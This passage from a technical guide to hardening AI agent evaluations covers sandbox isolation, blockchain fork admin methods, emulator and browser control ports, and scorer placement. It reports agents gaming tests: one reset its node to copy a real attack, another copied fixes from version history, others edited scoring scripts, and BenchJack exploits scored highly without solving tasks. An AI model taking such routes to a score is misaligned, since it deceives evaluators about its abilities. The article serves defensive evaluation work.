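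The harness could build images for the agent through a dedicated tool. Docker advises particular care with any program that creates containers for other people, because a malicious user could pass it parameters that make Docker create arbitrary containers. For the web shop, the safest tool would accept only a request to rebuild the shop, with no parameters.

#### A separate daemon inside a virtual machine

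If the agent needs a daemon, the evaluator can give it one of its own. Docker Sandboxes, launched in April 2026, runs each agent in a small virtual machine with a separate Docker Engine. The agent can build images and start containers there, but it has no path to the host's daemon. It can also act as root, because Docker relies on the virtual machine, not the user accounts inside it, to isolate the agent.

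Docker lists several things that this boundary doesn't cover:

- Some tool servers that a user connects to the agent run on the host. If one of them starts a container, it uses the host's Docker.
- With a directly shared working folder, the agent can change files that later execute on the host, such as scripts that run when someone commits or builds code. A private clone prevents such changes, but the agent can still read the whole original folder, including any passwords in it.
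- By default, the sandbox can use the host's SSH agent, a program that holds login keys. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can ask for a login or a signature.

The agent controls every container on its private daemon, which matters more to evaluators than to ordinary users of the product. If the harness runs the target or the scorer there, the agent can inspect or replace it. In the o1-preview case, a private daemon would have kept the model away from the host's daemon. But if the challenge container had been on the private daemon too, the model could still have obtained the flag the same way.

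#### Changing the kernel boundary

Evaluators can also stop the agent's programs from making system calls directly to the host's kernel. They can run the programs in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, or use a user-space kernel such as gVisor, an ordinary program that handles system calls in place of the host's kernel.

| | Ordinary container | User-space kernel | MicroVM |
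|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the agent's system calls | The host's kernel | A substitute program, with limited use of the host's kernel | The microVM's own kernel |
| Main barrier to an escape | Namespaces and reduced powers | The substitute program and the restrictions on it | Hardware-enforced virtualization |
| Protection if the host's daemon API is open to the agent | None | None | None |

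Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* covers both options and describes microVMs as the stronger. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a provisional guide from a group trying out the product, states that attackers have escaped from containers through kernel vulnerabilities, but that the same class of bugs doesn't break the virtualization around a microVM.

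Docker claims that microVMs end the trade-off between safety, speed and compatibility, but it is describing its own product. Google still warns of limitations in its sandboxes, including in their support for GPUs and other AI chips. The evaluator still has to restrict the agent's access to networks, folders and credentials separately.

gVisor intercepts the system calls of the programs in the sandbox. If a program asks for its own process number, for instance, gVisor looks the number up in its own table and never calls the host's kernel. Other requests do lead to calls to the host, but gVisor runs the substitute kernel under tight restrictions, so an attacker who took it over would still have limited access to the host's kernel. GPUs are a weak point, because gVisor doesn't mitigate all vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's drivers, as Google Cloud notes. This matters for evaluations in which the agent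 trains models.

A user-space kernel such as gVisor also has to be switched on. In Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for managing long-running sandboxes, this takes a single line in the sandbox's configuration. Someone can easily forget the line and get an ordinary container. Kubernetes also provides an example cluster policy that rejects any sandbox without the line, which is safer than relying on every task author to remember it.

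#### Default-deny network policy

A default-deny network policy blocks all traffic except to listed destinations. A policy that let the agent reach only the target would probably have prevented the o1-preview episode, whereas a microVM around the agent would not have. Network policy ranks below the kernel boundaries here mainly because someone has to write a correct list for every task, and because each permitted destination remains a possible way out.

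Some network policies allow traffic by default. Docker's *Network policies*, written for an early experimental version of its sandboxes, describes a default that allowed all web traffic except to private networks, the host and cloud metadata services. Confusingly, Docker called this permissive setting "allowlist mode". The Cambridge group starts with a stricter profile, which permits common development services and blocks everything else. The group keeps each project's additional destinations in a file next to the code so a colleague can review them.

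The same task may also have different protection on different systems. Many, but not necessarily all, Kubernetes networking add-ons enforce its network policies, so the evaluator has to check whether theirs does. METR warns that the network guarantees of its Hawk platform on Kubernetes don't apply to Docker or other providers. A researcher who moves a task from the cluster to a laptop for a quick test could lose some of those guarantees without editing the task.

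Docker's filter checks where a request is going but not what it contains. If the evaluator allows a large code-hosting site, the agent can reach everything published there and may be able to send data out through it. Some techniques can also disguise traffic to a forbidden site as traffic to a permitted one.

#### Identities without cluster rights

The last defence limits what an agent can do if it gets past the others. Sandbox pods need a service account with no added rights, and no token unless the task requires one. The runner should have a separate account with only the permissions it uses. Kubernetes also recommends giving nodes few cloud permissions and blocking pods from the metadata service. Microsoft's *Restricting cloud metadata API access* describes ways to block this access, such as network policies for pods or, on Amazon's cloud, a limit on network hops.

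These measures don't stop an agent from exploiting the kernel. An agent that gains root on a node may be able to use the credentials of the other pods there. By default, Kubernetes can place any pod on any node, so a sandbox could share a node with the runner, which has permission to create pods. Placement rules can keep runners and sandboxes on separate nodes.

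## Forked blockchain nodes, phone emulators, desktop machines and browsers

An agent that can't reach the container runtime may still find a control plane inside its environment. In many test environments, as in the web shop's database, one program both answers ordinary requests and accepts commands to rewrite its own state. This is convenient on a developer's own computer, where the same person sends both, but an evaluator has to separate the requests from the commands.

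### What forking a blockchain means

A blockchain is a public record of transactions, grouped into numbered batches called blocks, that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum and similar chains, the record also contains smart contracts, programs that can hold money and pay it out according to their code. Each ordinary account has a private key, and the chain accepts a payment from the account only if someone has signed it with that key. Other programs use the chain through a node, a computer that answers requests about the record and passes on new transactions.

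In testing, forking a chain means starting a private copy of it from a chosen block. The copy has the same contracts and balances that the real chain had at that block, but new transactions change only the copy. An agent can therefore steal from a copy of a contract that once held millions of dollars without anyone losing money.

Evaluators use forks to test whether agents can exploit faulty contracts. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programs, built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together produced working exploits for 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Such a figure is informative only if the money moved under the chain's ordinary rules.

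### Two groups of methods on one node

Many of these tests use Anvil, an in-memory development node from the Foundry toolkit that can fork Ethereum or a compatible chain at a chosen block (Foundry, *Anvil*). According to Foundry's *RPC method reference*, Anvil serves the standard Ethereum methods and custom methods for manipulating the node while it runs. The standard methods read balances, query contracts and submit signed transactions, while the custom ones give the caller much more authority.

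| Admin power | Why a developer wants it | What it could do to an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Set an account's balance | To fund a test account | Create a profit without an exploit |
| Replace a contract's code or stored data | To try out a change | Make the task easier, or introduce a bug that was never there |
| Impersonate an account | To test what the owner of a contract can do | Spend another account's money without its key |
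| Move the clock | To test a loan that matures in a year | Skip a waiting period |
| Reset the node to another block | To start the next test cleanly | Erase evidence, or reveal later transactions |

A program that can send the node standard requests can normally send these too, because both go to the same address. An evaluator who gives an agent "access to the chain" through an unprotected Anvil node therefore gives it all of these powers.

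Anvil also creates ten accounts by default, each with 10,000 ether (Ethereum's currency), and their keys are publicly known. Foundry warns developers to replace them when forking the main Ethereum chain. Blocking the admin methods wouldn't stop an agent from spending from these accounts, because it could use ordinary signed transactions.

### A balance check that an admin change satisfies

In a hypothetical task, a contract holds 50 ether in deposits and has a bug in its withdrawal code. The agent starts with 10 ether in its account and has to show that the bug is exploitable. At the end of the run, the scorer reads the account's balance and awards a pass if it is at least 40 ether.

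Suppose one agent exploits the bug and withdraws 45 ether. After fees, it has slightly less than 55 ether and passes. A second agent never finds the bug but uses the node's admin power to set its balance to 55 ether. It passes too, although the contract still holds all 50 of the savers' ether.

A profit is evidence of an exploit only because users on the real chain can't set their own balances. The admin methods remove that restriction, so a profit is no longer evidence of the agent's skill. The scorer could also check that the contract lost what the agent gained, which would catch the second agent here. But the contract's balance is on the same node, and the agent can change it with the same admin methods.

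Another approach is to score how the agent reached the result. *EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can turn instructions such as "swap 0.1 BNB to USDT" into working transactions. In a typical single-action task, the change in state is worth only 30 of 100 points, and the rest are for a successful transaction, the right contract and the right function. The pass mark is 60, so a balance change alone would fail. This works because the evaluator knows the right route in advance. An exploit task tests whether the agent can find the route, so the evaluator can't score it the same way. Even in *EVM-QuestBench*, scores for multi-step tasks depend on the final state, with a deduction for unnecessary steps.

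### An agent that reset its own node

There seems to be only one public report of an agent using a test node's admin methods, and that agent did not change a balance. In a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Daejun Park and Matt Gleason describe asking OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.4, to reproduce 20 past attacks on Ethereum contracts. In each, the attacker profited by distorting a price that a contract relied on.

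On the first attempt, the agent wrote a profitable exploit in 10 of the 20 cases. The researchers then discovered that it had looked up the real attacks. They had given it a block explorer, a service for searching a chain's history, so that it could read the contracts' source code, but the explorer also listed transactions from after the target block. After the researchers restricted the explorer to source code and interface descriptions, fixed the local Anvil node at the target block and blocked all other outside connections, the success rate fell to 2 in 20.

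The restricted setup still let the agent read the node's configuration and reset the fork. In one case, the agent was struggling to analyse a contract with no published source code. It requested the node's configuration, which included the address and API key of the company supplying the chain's data. A firewall stopped it from using that address directly, but it then used the node's reset function to move the fork to a later block, studied the real attack there, returned the node to the original block and wrote a working exploit.

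The agent had access to the node's own address, which let it choose which part of the blockchain's history the node would serve. As a result, the agent copied an attack that it was supposed to construct itself. Park and Gleason fixed this by putting the node behind a proxy that allows only standard methods.

Park and Gleason describe this as the agent escaping the sandbox, which is a little misleading because the firewall held and the agent got what it needed from a service it was allowed to use. In the o1-preview case, too, a program with more access acted on the agent's behalf. Park and Gleason had given the agent Foundry's command-line tools, which can call any method on the node, so it had this capability from the start, although they write that it used tools it was never explicitly given.

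Checking the node's final state would not have caught this, because the agent had restored the node to its earlier state. Defences for a forked node therefore have to address both the invented balance and the look into the future.

### A separate admin address

Tenderly, which hosts simulated chains for developers, gives each chain two addresses. Its *Virtual TestNets* calls the admin address "God mode" and describes the other as a standard link that developers can make public. The methods that change state work only through the admin address, according to Tenderly's *Custom RPC Methods*.

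In the savings example, the evaluator uses the admin address to put 10 ether in the agent's account, but gives the agent only the public address. When the second agent tries to set its balance to 55 ether, the request fails. The scorer reads a balance of about 10 ether, and the agent fails the task.

The evaluator doesn't need to maintain a list of dangerous methods, because Tenderly already separates them from the rest. But the admin address must stay out of the sandbox, including setup scripts, configuration files and logs that the agent can read. The simulated chain is a hosted service, so an otherwise offline sandbox needs a network route to it.

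Tenderly represents each admin call as a call to a special virtual contract, which leaves a trace that the evaluator can search for after a run. But one of Anvil's admin methods turns off the node's logging, so the node's own log can't reliably show that an agent didn't call those methods. Records from a proxy outside the sandbox would be better evidence.

Comparing balances with the chain's record of token transfers is an unreliable way to detect invented money. Tenderly's documentation describes one method that writes a new token balance without recording a transfer, and another that adds tokens and records a synthetic transfer to keep other software in sync. A scorer that counts transfers could treat the second kind of change as ordinary income.

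### A filter that passes only named methods

The evaluator can also put a proxy between the agent and the node. The proxy checks the method name in each request, forwards requests for permitted methods and rejects the rest. In the savings example, it rejects the request to set the balance, so the second agent still has its original 10 ether. It would also have stopped the agent in Park and Gleason's test from reading the node's configuration or resetting it.

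Organisers of hacking contests faced this problem before most AI evaluators did. Tong's *Hosting an Ethereum CTF Challenge, the Easy Way* describes setting up a challenge for a 2022 contest in which each player got a private Anvil fork. Players won by draining more than 90% of a contract's money, which the scorer checked by reading the contract's balance. The hosting software needed a secret key, and Tong warns that if the organiser forgets to set it, players can cheat by calling the Anvil node directly. The players here were human, but the check was much like the one in the savings example.

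Halborn, a blockchain security company, publishes a filter for such contests. Players connect to the filter's port because the Anvil node listens on a port they can't reach. Organisers can set the filter to block listed methods or to allow only listed methods.

An evaluator should filter Anvil's methods with an allowlist rather than a blocklist. Anvil accepts many of its admin methods under several names, for compatibility with other development tools, so a blocklist that misses one alias leaves the method available. The allowlist needs exact method names rather than prefixes, because Anvil serves some nonstandard methods under the same prefix as the standard ones, including one that executes a transaction from any sender, signed or not.

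The variety of names also annoys developers. Kaczor (2024), in *Cheatcalls EIP*, complained that development nodes implement slightly different sets of methods that behave differently, and proposed a standard set whose names share a prefix. The aim was to save developers time, but a common prefix would also make the methods easier to filter.

Some standard methods can also reveal answers. chainflag's *ctf-eth-env*, another contest tool, is designed for a chain that all players share. It disallows ordinary methods for reading blocks because players were finding other people's solutions in the chain's history and replaying them. A private fork fixed at a block from before the attack avoids this problem, provided the agent can't move the fork to a later block.

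The filter is useful only if the agent has no other route to the node. In SCONE-bench, the forked node runs inside the agent's container, and the agent has a shell with Foundry's tools. A filter in the same container would do little, because the agent could connect directly to the node's port. Xiao and colleagues describe no filter and no separate node for scoring. They also report no agent misusing the admin methods, and nothing published suggests that access to them affected the results.

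Keeping all admin methods away from an agent that writes exploits would be too strict. A human security researcher would use them to test ideas, for instance by giving a test account more money to see whether an attack works at a larger scale. An agent can reasonably have a practice node with full admin access, as long as the node can't reveal the answer and the scorer never reads from the node.

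### Scoring on a fresh copy

With this separation, the harness takes what the agent submits, such as a script or a list of signed transactions, runs it on a new fork started at the original block, and measures the result there. It does not use the state of the node the agent worked on.

In the savings example, the second agent's 55 ether exists only on the old node, and its account on the new one starts with 10 ether again. Its submission contains no working exploit, so the balance doesn't rise and the agent fails. The first agent's submission withdraws the 45 ether again and passes.

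*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores exploits roughly this way, using 541 past attacks on nine chains. The agent submits its exploit as a Foundry test file, and the scorer runs the file on a fork at the historical block and compares the profit with the original attacker's. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% on these tasks.

A fresh copy protects the score only if the submission can't use admin powers. Foundry test files can contain special commands, some of which do the same things as a node's admin methods. Huang and colleagues use one to replace a contract's code when they score a patch. A harness therefore has to restrict the commands in any test files it accepts, or accept only ordinary signed transactions. The prompts in *CyberChainBench* include a list of forbidden actions, but the paper omits the list and doesn't explain whether the harness enforces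 it.

The scorer's location also matters. In *CyberChainBench*, the tool server that checks exploits runs inside the agent's container. The agent therefore shares a container with the program that creates the fork, even if the fork is fresh.

Restoring a snapshot before each task is a weaker measure. Yang and colleagues do this to keep one task's transactions from affecting the next, but the validator still reads the same fork on which the model's transactions ran. Their main protection is to withhold the account's private key. The model writes code that prepares a transaction, and the evaluation process signs and sends it. This keeps the model from authorising its own payments, but a node's admin methods don't need a key. The model's code also receives the node's address, so the protection depends on which requests the sandbox lets that code send.

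Scoring on a fresh copy would not have prevented the shortcut in Park and Gleason's test, because the exploit that the agent derived from the real attack works just as well on a new fork. The evaluator needs a filter or a separate admin address to control what the agent can learn, and a fresh copy further protects the measured profit. An evaluator who can implement only one of these should probably choose the filter, since it addresses both problems if the agent has no way around it.

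Even then, other services may reveal the answer. *CyberChainBench* does not give agents on exploit tasks its own tool for tracing past transactions, but its network proxy permits block explorers and archive nodes, which hold a chain's full history. Unless the proxy also checks the content of each request, an agent with a shell could query those services directly. The paper reports no agent doing so, but the transcripts would be worth searching, given what happened with the block explorer in the a16z crypto test.

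### Phones, desktops and browsers

Environments for agents that use graphical interfaces have a similar problem. Software companies have long tested their apps by having programs press buttons and inspect the result, and benchmarks for agents use the same control interfaces. Well-known examples are AndroidWorld, with 116 tasks in 20 Android apps; OSWorld, with 369 tasks on a desktop computer; and WebArena, with 812 tasks on self-hosted websites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository.

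| Environment | Control interface | What the harness uses it for | Can the agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's emulated phone | Android's debug bridge | Preparing apps, carrying out taps and typing, reading app data for the scorer | Not through its normal actions, but possibly if it has a shell on the host |
| OSWorld's virtual machine | A control server inside the guest | Taking screenshots, running commands, copying files in and out | Yes, from a program or terminal in the guest |
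| Chrome in OSWorld | The remote-debugging port | Opening tabs and inspecting them for the scorer | Yes, from a program or terminal in the guest |
| WebArena's browser | The connection from an automation library | Carrying out clicks and typing, inspecting pages for the scorer | Not through its normal actions |

These are weaknesses in the design of the environments. There seems to be no public report of an agent under test using one of these interfaces to change its score. Researchers used an auditing tool called BenchJack to get high scores on OSWorld and WebArena without doing the tasks, but they were deliberately looking for flaws.

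#### The phone's debug bridge and console

An Android emulator is a program that imitates a phone. Developers control it through the Android Debug Bridge, which can install apps, copy files and open a shell on the phone, often with root access. The emulator also has a console for simulating outside events, such as an incoming call, a text message or a change of location.

AndroidWorld uses the debug bridge at every stage of a run. If the task is to add a contact, the harness uses the bridge to clear the old contacts, carry out the agent's taps and typing, and check whether the new contact is in the phone's data. For messaging tasks, it uses the console to send text messages to the phone.

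The agent normally sees a screenshot and a list of the items on the screen. It chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as tapping, typing, scrolling and opening an app. The harness translates each action into a command and sends it over the same bridge that carries the evaluator's commands, so only the harness's code keeps the two apart. This is sound as long as the agent can send only the listed actions.

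A coding agent with a shell on the computer running the emulator may be able to use the debug bridge itself and write the contact straight into the phone's data. The scorer would find the right contact, but the agent would not have shown that it can use the app. The emulator's console requires a token for most commands, but the token is in a file in the user's home directory, where a shell running as the same user can read it. The simplest fix is to run the emulator on a different machine or under a different account, and let the agent reach it only through the list of actions.

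#### The server inside the desktop

OSWorld gives the agent a complete virtual machine with ordinary programs such as a browser, an office suite and an image editor. The harness uses a small web server inside this guest machine to get screenshots, put files in place before a task, and fetch the files that the scorer needs afterwards.

In one common setup, the agent's actions are short Python programs that move the mouse and press keys. The harness sends them to the same server, which runs them in the guest, so the agent can do much of what the server can. Limiting the agent to a fixed list of clicks and keystrokes only partly restricts it, because it can still click to open a terminal.

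An agent that reaches the guest server gains little extra power over the guest, so the main risk is to scoring. The scorer usually runs outside the virtual machine, but it gets its evidence through the guest server, on a machine the agent may control. As with METR's execd, an authenticated connection can still deliver a false file. Shutting the machine down and reading its disk from outside is safer, but this doesn't work for tasks whose result exists only in a running program.

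OSWorld does keep one important function, resetting the machine, outside the guest. The harness starts a new task by restoring a snapshot through the virtualization software or the cloud provider. The agent can damage its own desktop, but it has no ordinary way to reach the system that restores it.

#### The browser's debugging port

Chrome can open a remote-debugging port, which lets another program open tabs, run scripts in pages, read cookies and intercept network traffic. The port has no password and normally accepts connections only from the same computer. In 2025, Google made Chrome ignore requests to open the port for a user's normal profile, because criminals had been using it to steal cookies. Test browsers use separate profiles, so the change doesn't protect them.

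OSWorld opens this port in the guest so the harness can prepare browser tasks and check them, for example by reading which pages are open. Restricting the port to connections from the same computer doesn't stop an agent that can open a terminal there. The agent could use the port to do the task faster, which might be legitimate, or to alter what the scorer will see. Task designers should decide which of these uses they accept, and the answer depends on whether the benchmark measures visual computer use or only task completion.

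WebArena has a stronger separation. Its harness runs the browser through Playwright, an automation library, and the agent can only request actions such as clicking, typing or going to an address. Playwright normally controls the browser through a private connection that doesn't need an open network port and that web pages can't use. An agent with a shell on the same machine, under the same account, would be much harder to keep away from that connection.

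Some WebArena tasks give the agent an administrator's login to the shop's management site because the task is to run the shop. That login belongs to the agent plane, even though it lets the agent change prices and customer records. The evaluator can rebuild the site by following WebArena's instructions to replace its containers from outside, which the agent can't do from the browser.

VisualWebArena, a later benchmark with image-based tasks, has a reset function more like the web shop's reset endpoint. The function is on the benchmark's classified-ads site, at the same address as the ads. A token protects it, but the default token is in the public setup instructions. An agent limited to clicking and typing would probably have trouble using the function, and there are no reports of any agent trying. An agent with a shell and a network route to the site would find it much easier. An evaluator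 can fix most of this by choosing a new token before the first run and blocking the reset function on the agent's network.

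## Scorers, tests and reference answers

In the desktop and blockchain environments, the scorer often has to take its evidence from a machine the agent controls. Coding tasks have the same problem in a more basic form. To check whether the agent fixed the web shop's refund bug, the scorer has to run the shop's code, some of which the agent has rewritten.

How much the agent can influence its score depends mostly on where the scorer runs. The reference answers need separate protection so that the agent can't find them.

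### Three places to run a scorer

The scorer can run in the agent's live environment while the agent is still working. For the web shop, the scorer could be a test script in the shop's folder. The agent runs it after each change, and the harness records the last result. Programmers work this way every day, and the agent gets useful feedback. But the agent can edit the script, the expected refunds and the file that holds the result. It may do so without meaning to cheat, for instance because it thinks a test is wrong.

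The harness can also wait until the agent has stopped and then run the scorer in the same environment. It usually copies the tests in at that point, so the agent cannot have read or edited them. The agent may still have changed anything the tests depend on, such as the program that runs them, the programming language's libraries or the shop's configuration. Processes that the agent started may also still be running, and if the scorer writes the score to a file in the sandbox, they may be able to write there too.

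In the third arrangement, the scorer runs in a separate environment that receives only declared artifacts, the files the task's author listed in advance. For the web shop, the artifact would be the changed source code, which the harness would install on a clean copy of the shop with a fresh database. Changes the agent made to its own sandbox affect the score only if they are in the artifact.

The refund tests have to execute the artifact, and the agent still controls its contents. If the shop's code runs in the same process as the tests, it may be able to interfere with them. A safer scorer starts the shop in one container and sends it refund requests from another, so the agent's code can affect only the shop's replies.

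None of these arrangements protects reference answers that the agent can already read. An agent that finds the expected refunds can write code that returns them, and a scorer in a clean environment will pass that code.

### How much a reachable scorer adds to a score

Suppose an agent solves a share p of the tasks honestly and passes a share h of the rest by reaching the scorer. The rest is 1 − p of the tasks, so the reported score is:

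p + (1 − p)h

With p = 0.4 and h = 0.3, the agent honestly solves 40 of 100 tasks and gets false passes on 18 of the other 60, for a reported score of 0.58. A second agent that solves 50 tasks and leaves the scorer alone gets 0.50, so it ranks lower despite solving more tasks.

For the same h, a weak agent gains more than a strong one. False passes add 27 points to the score of an agent that honestly solves 10% of the tasks, but only 6 points to the score of one that honestly solves 80%. The gap between these two agents shrinks from 70 points to 49. A reachable scorer can therefore make agents look more alike as well as more capable.

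Suppose an agent solves a fraction p of the tasks and passes a fraction h of the rest by exploiting access to the scorer. An evaluator who knows h can calculate p from the score, since p = (score − h)/(1 − h). In practice h is hard to estimate, because it depends on how many of the unsolved tasks leave the scorer within the agent's reach and how often the agent exploits that access. Inspecting the harness gives some idea of the first, and reading transcripts gives some idea of the second.

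The formula counts only false passes on tasks the agent would otherwise have failed. An agent may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved, which adds nothing to its score. Subtracting every suspicious pass from the total can therefore make an agent look worse than it is.

### Answers left in the version history

IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, has a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, where an agent receives a real bug report from an open-source project and has to write a patch. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a report on the model's GitHub page that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying them from the projects' version histories.

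A version history records all past changes to a program. The copy in the sandbox included the change that the project's developers later made to fix the bug. The agent needed only read access to the history to use this fix.

A quarter of 81.4% is about 20 percentage points. Without copying, the model would have scored between about 61%, if it had failed all of those tasks, and 81.4%, if it had solved them all. At the low end, it copied answers on roughly half of the tasks it couldn't solve. The count of copied answers can't narrow this range, so the evaluator has to remove the later changes from the history and run the tasks again.

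Moving the scorer to a separate environment would not have helped, because the copied patch is correct and passes any fair test. The same was true of the exploit that the agent in a16z crypto's test derived from the real attack.

NetArena, a benchmark of computer network management, has one group of 5,000 questions whose answers are all in its public code repository. A sandbox with neither the repository nor internet access would keep the answers from the agent during a run, although the model may already have seen them in training. Wang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they argue that isolation can't fix it because the answers ship with the tasks.

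### Locking the scorer and locking the answers

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested protecting the scorer and protecting the answers separately. Their agents had to improve a machine learning model by editing code in a workspace that also contained the evaluation script and the held-out test data. The three tasks were to predict credit risk, classify small images and classify sentences as positive or negative.

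An agent could cheat by changing how the evaluation script computed or reported the score, or by using the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen wrote scripts that always attempted both, and ran them 120 times with each of two language models under four sets of rules.

| Rules | Scorer | Test data during training | Which attacks succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No locks | The agent can edit it | Readable | Both, in every run |
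| Evaluator locked | A clean copy outside the workspace | Readable | Use of test data, in every run |
| Test data locked | The agent can edit it | Blocked | Tampering, in every run |
| Both locked | A clean copy outside the workspace | Blocked | Neither, in any run |

Under the evaluator lock, the agent could still edit the script in its workspace, but the edits no longer affected the score. This is better than trying to prevent every edit, and it also lets the evaluator record the attempt.

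Because the scripts show only what is possible, not what agents normally do, Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents with an ordinary instruction to improve the score, for 240 runs per model under each set of rules. These agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in about 50% of runs and never tried to read the test data. The tampering succeeded wherever the agent could edit the scorer and never succeeded when the evaluator was locked.

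The 50% attempt rate is a poor guide to other agents. Atinafu and Cohen counted any change to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever its purpose, and they tested only two modest open models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen. They also ran two agent designs equally often, so the rate could mean that one design edited the script every time and the other never did. The result for the locks is more useful, because a scorer that ignores the workspace copy of the script works the same way whichever model edited it.

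Atinafu and Cohen checked for false alarms by running an agent that changed nothing. Their detectors never flagged it for cheating. With no locks, though, the reported score differed from the trusted one in 7 of 120 runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. The researchers labelled these runs inconclusive rather than treating them as tampering, because noise in the benchmark can also make two scores disagree.

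Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by about 25–31% with the ordinary agents. Locking both the evaluator and the test data added only about 2% for the agent that changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute most of the difference to extra rounds of evaluation and trusted checks when agents keep editing. The slowdown seems acceptable for a published comparison, though it would add up in a large training run.

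No attacks succeeded with both locks on, but Atinafu and Cohen measured only two kinds of cheating. Their experiment did not include sandbox escapes or attacks on the kernel.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues looked for these weaknesses in benchmarks that AI companies actually use. They first reviewed public cases of reward hacking and earlier work, including the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and sorted the causes into eight classes:

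- **Isolation failure.** The agent and the scorer share an environment, or even a process.
- **Answers shipped with the test.** The agent can reach the reference solution, in a local file or on the internet.
- **Remote code execution.** The scorer executes text that the agent supplied, or parses it in a way that can execute it. This can happen even when the two are on different machines.
- **Prompt injection of a model judge.** The agent's answer goes into the judge's prompt in a way that lets the judge mistake it for instructions. In WebArena, no marker separates the agent's answer from the grading criteria.
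- **Weak string matching.** The scorer accepts an answer because it contains the expected words or numbers somewhere.
- **Gaps in evaluation logic.** The scorer checks something easier than the task. In MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, a grader that crashes returns no score, and the code that follows doesn't treat this as a failure.
- **Trusting untrusted output.** The scorer relies on a signal, such as a results file, that the agent could have influenced.
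- **Excessive permissions.** The agent has powers that the task doesn't require.

SWE-bench's flaw belongs to the seventh class. Its scorer trusts test output that the submission can influence.

In AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, the container that handles database tasks runs as root and has access to the host's Docker socket. It needs neither, because the tasks only compare answers with the contents of a database. These permissions would not change a score by themselves, but the same part of AgentBench also has a remote code execution flaw. With access to the socket, an agent that exploited this flaw could control the host as well as its own score.

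The classes overlap, so they are more helpful for finding flaws than for counting them. Wang and colleagues list SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, under untrusted output in their results, but also use it as their example of an isolation failure. Both labels are reasonable, since the scorer's output is untrustworthy because the submission runs alongside the tests.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

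BenchJack, a tool Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, directs a coding agent (Claude Code in the experiments) through an audit. The coding agent first maps the harness, including the places where output from the agent under test enters the scorer. Then it searches the code for the eight classes of flaw, with some help from programs that look for known dangerous patterns. Finally, it writes an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, and runs it to see whether it works.

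The researchers set rules to keep the result relevant to real evaluations. The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way, with a default or minimal agent, and can't alter the harness beforehand. It can use only information a model could see and actions a model could take during a run.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Main flaw behind the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 500 | Trusting untrusted output |
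| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 731 | Isolation failure, trusting untrusted output |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 17 | Isolation failure, trusting untrusted output |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 75 | Answers shipped with the test, gaps in evaluation logic |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | Isolation failure |
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal use | 89 | Isolation failure |
| OSWorld | Desktop use | 369 | Trusting untrusted output |
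| WebArena | Web browsing | 812 | Answers shipped with the test, weak string matching |
| NetArena | Network management | 5,030 | Remote code execution |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 903 | Remote code execution |

BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. It scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, because the tasks there are too varied for one exploit to cover them all, though the exploit passed every database task.

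In terms of the formula, p was zero and the reported score was h. The audit shows that someone who sets out to raise h can get it close to 1 on nine well-known benchmarks. BenchJack could study the harness's code in advance and had instructions to look for flaws, which an ordinary agent may never notice, so the audit doesn't show that any published score is false. Still, the exploits used only what an agent has during a run, and the IQuest-Coder-V1 case shows that models do take some shortcuts of this kind.

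The audit found 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how far a score can be wrong. A bug in one of WebArena's 812 tasks barely changes the score, but a single flaw in a scorer shared by all tasks can make the benchmark worthless. Isolation failures were relatively few, but each could usually be exploited on every task. Remote code execution flaws were common and severe, but exploiting most of them took separate work for each task.

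Wang and colleagues present auditing as an alternative to searching transcripts for cheating. They object that these searches happen after the run, cost money every time and miss cases. Those criticisms are fair, but audits can't replace the searches. An audit can show that an agent could have reached the scorer, but confirming that it did requires a record of the run.

### Why patches often failed

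The researchers then gave a second coding agent the exploits and the list of flaws and had it patch the benchmarks. When they reran the original exploits, almost all failed. A maintainer who stopped there would have concluded that the benchmarks were fixed.

But when BenchJack audited the patched versions and was free to write new exploits, the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among those that remained highly exploitable. Rerunning a known exploit tests only whether the patch blocks that exploit, not whether an agent could find another.

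Wang and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing bugs from design choices. A bug is a local mistake in a harness that otherwise keeps the agent and scorer apart. If the web shop's scorer accepts "150" when the correct refund is "15", a developer can fix it by making the comparison exact. But if the scorer runs in the same process as the agent's code, each patch blocks one way for that code to interfere and leaves others open. They call such flaws "design choices to be undone" because patching the code doesn't move the trust boundary.

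They attribute the gains in the four benchmarks that improved to strong isolation, deterministic scoring and structured parsing of output. This is plausible but doesn't fit every case neatly. SWE-bench Pro improved even though it had the same two main flaws as FrontierSWE, one of which was an isolation failure. Evidently, knowing a flaw's class isn't enough to predict whether a patch will hold.

For these four benchmarks, the researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair up to three times. The share of hackable tasks fell with each round and ended below 10% on all four, reaching zero on OSWorld and WebArena.

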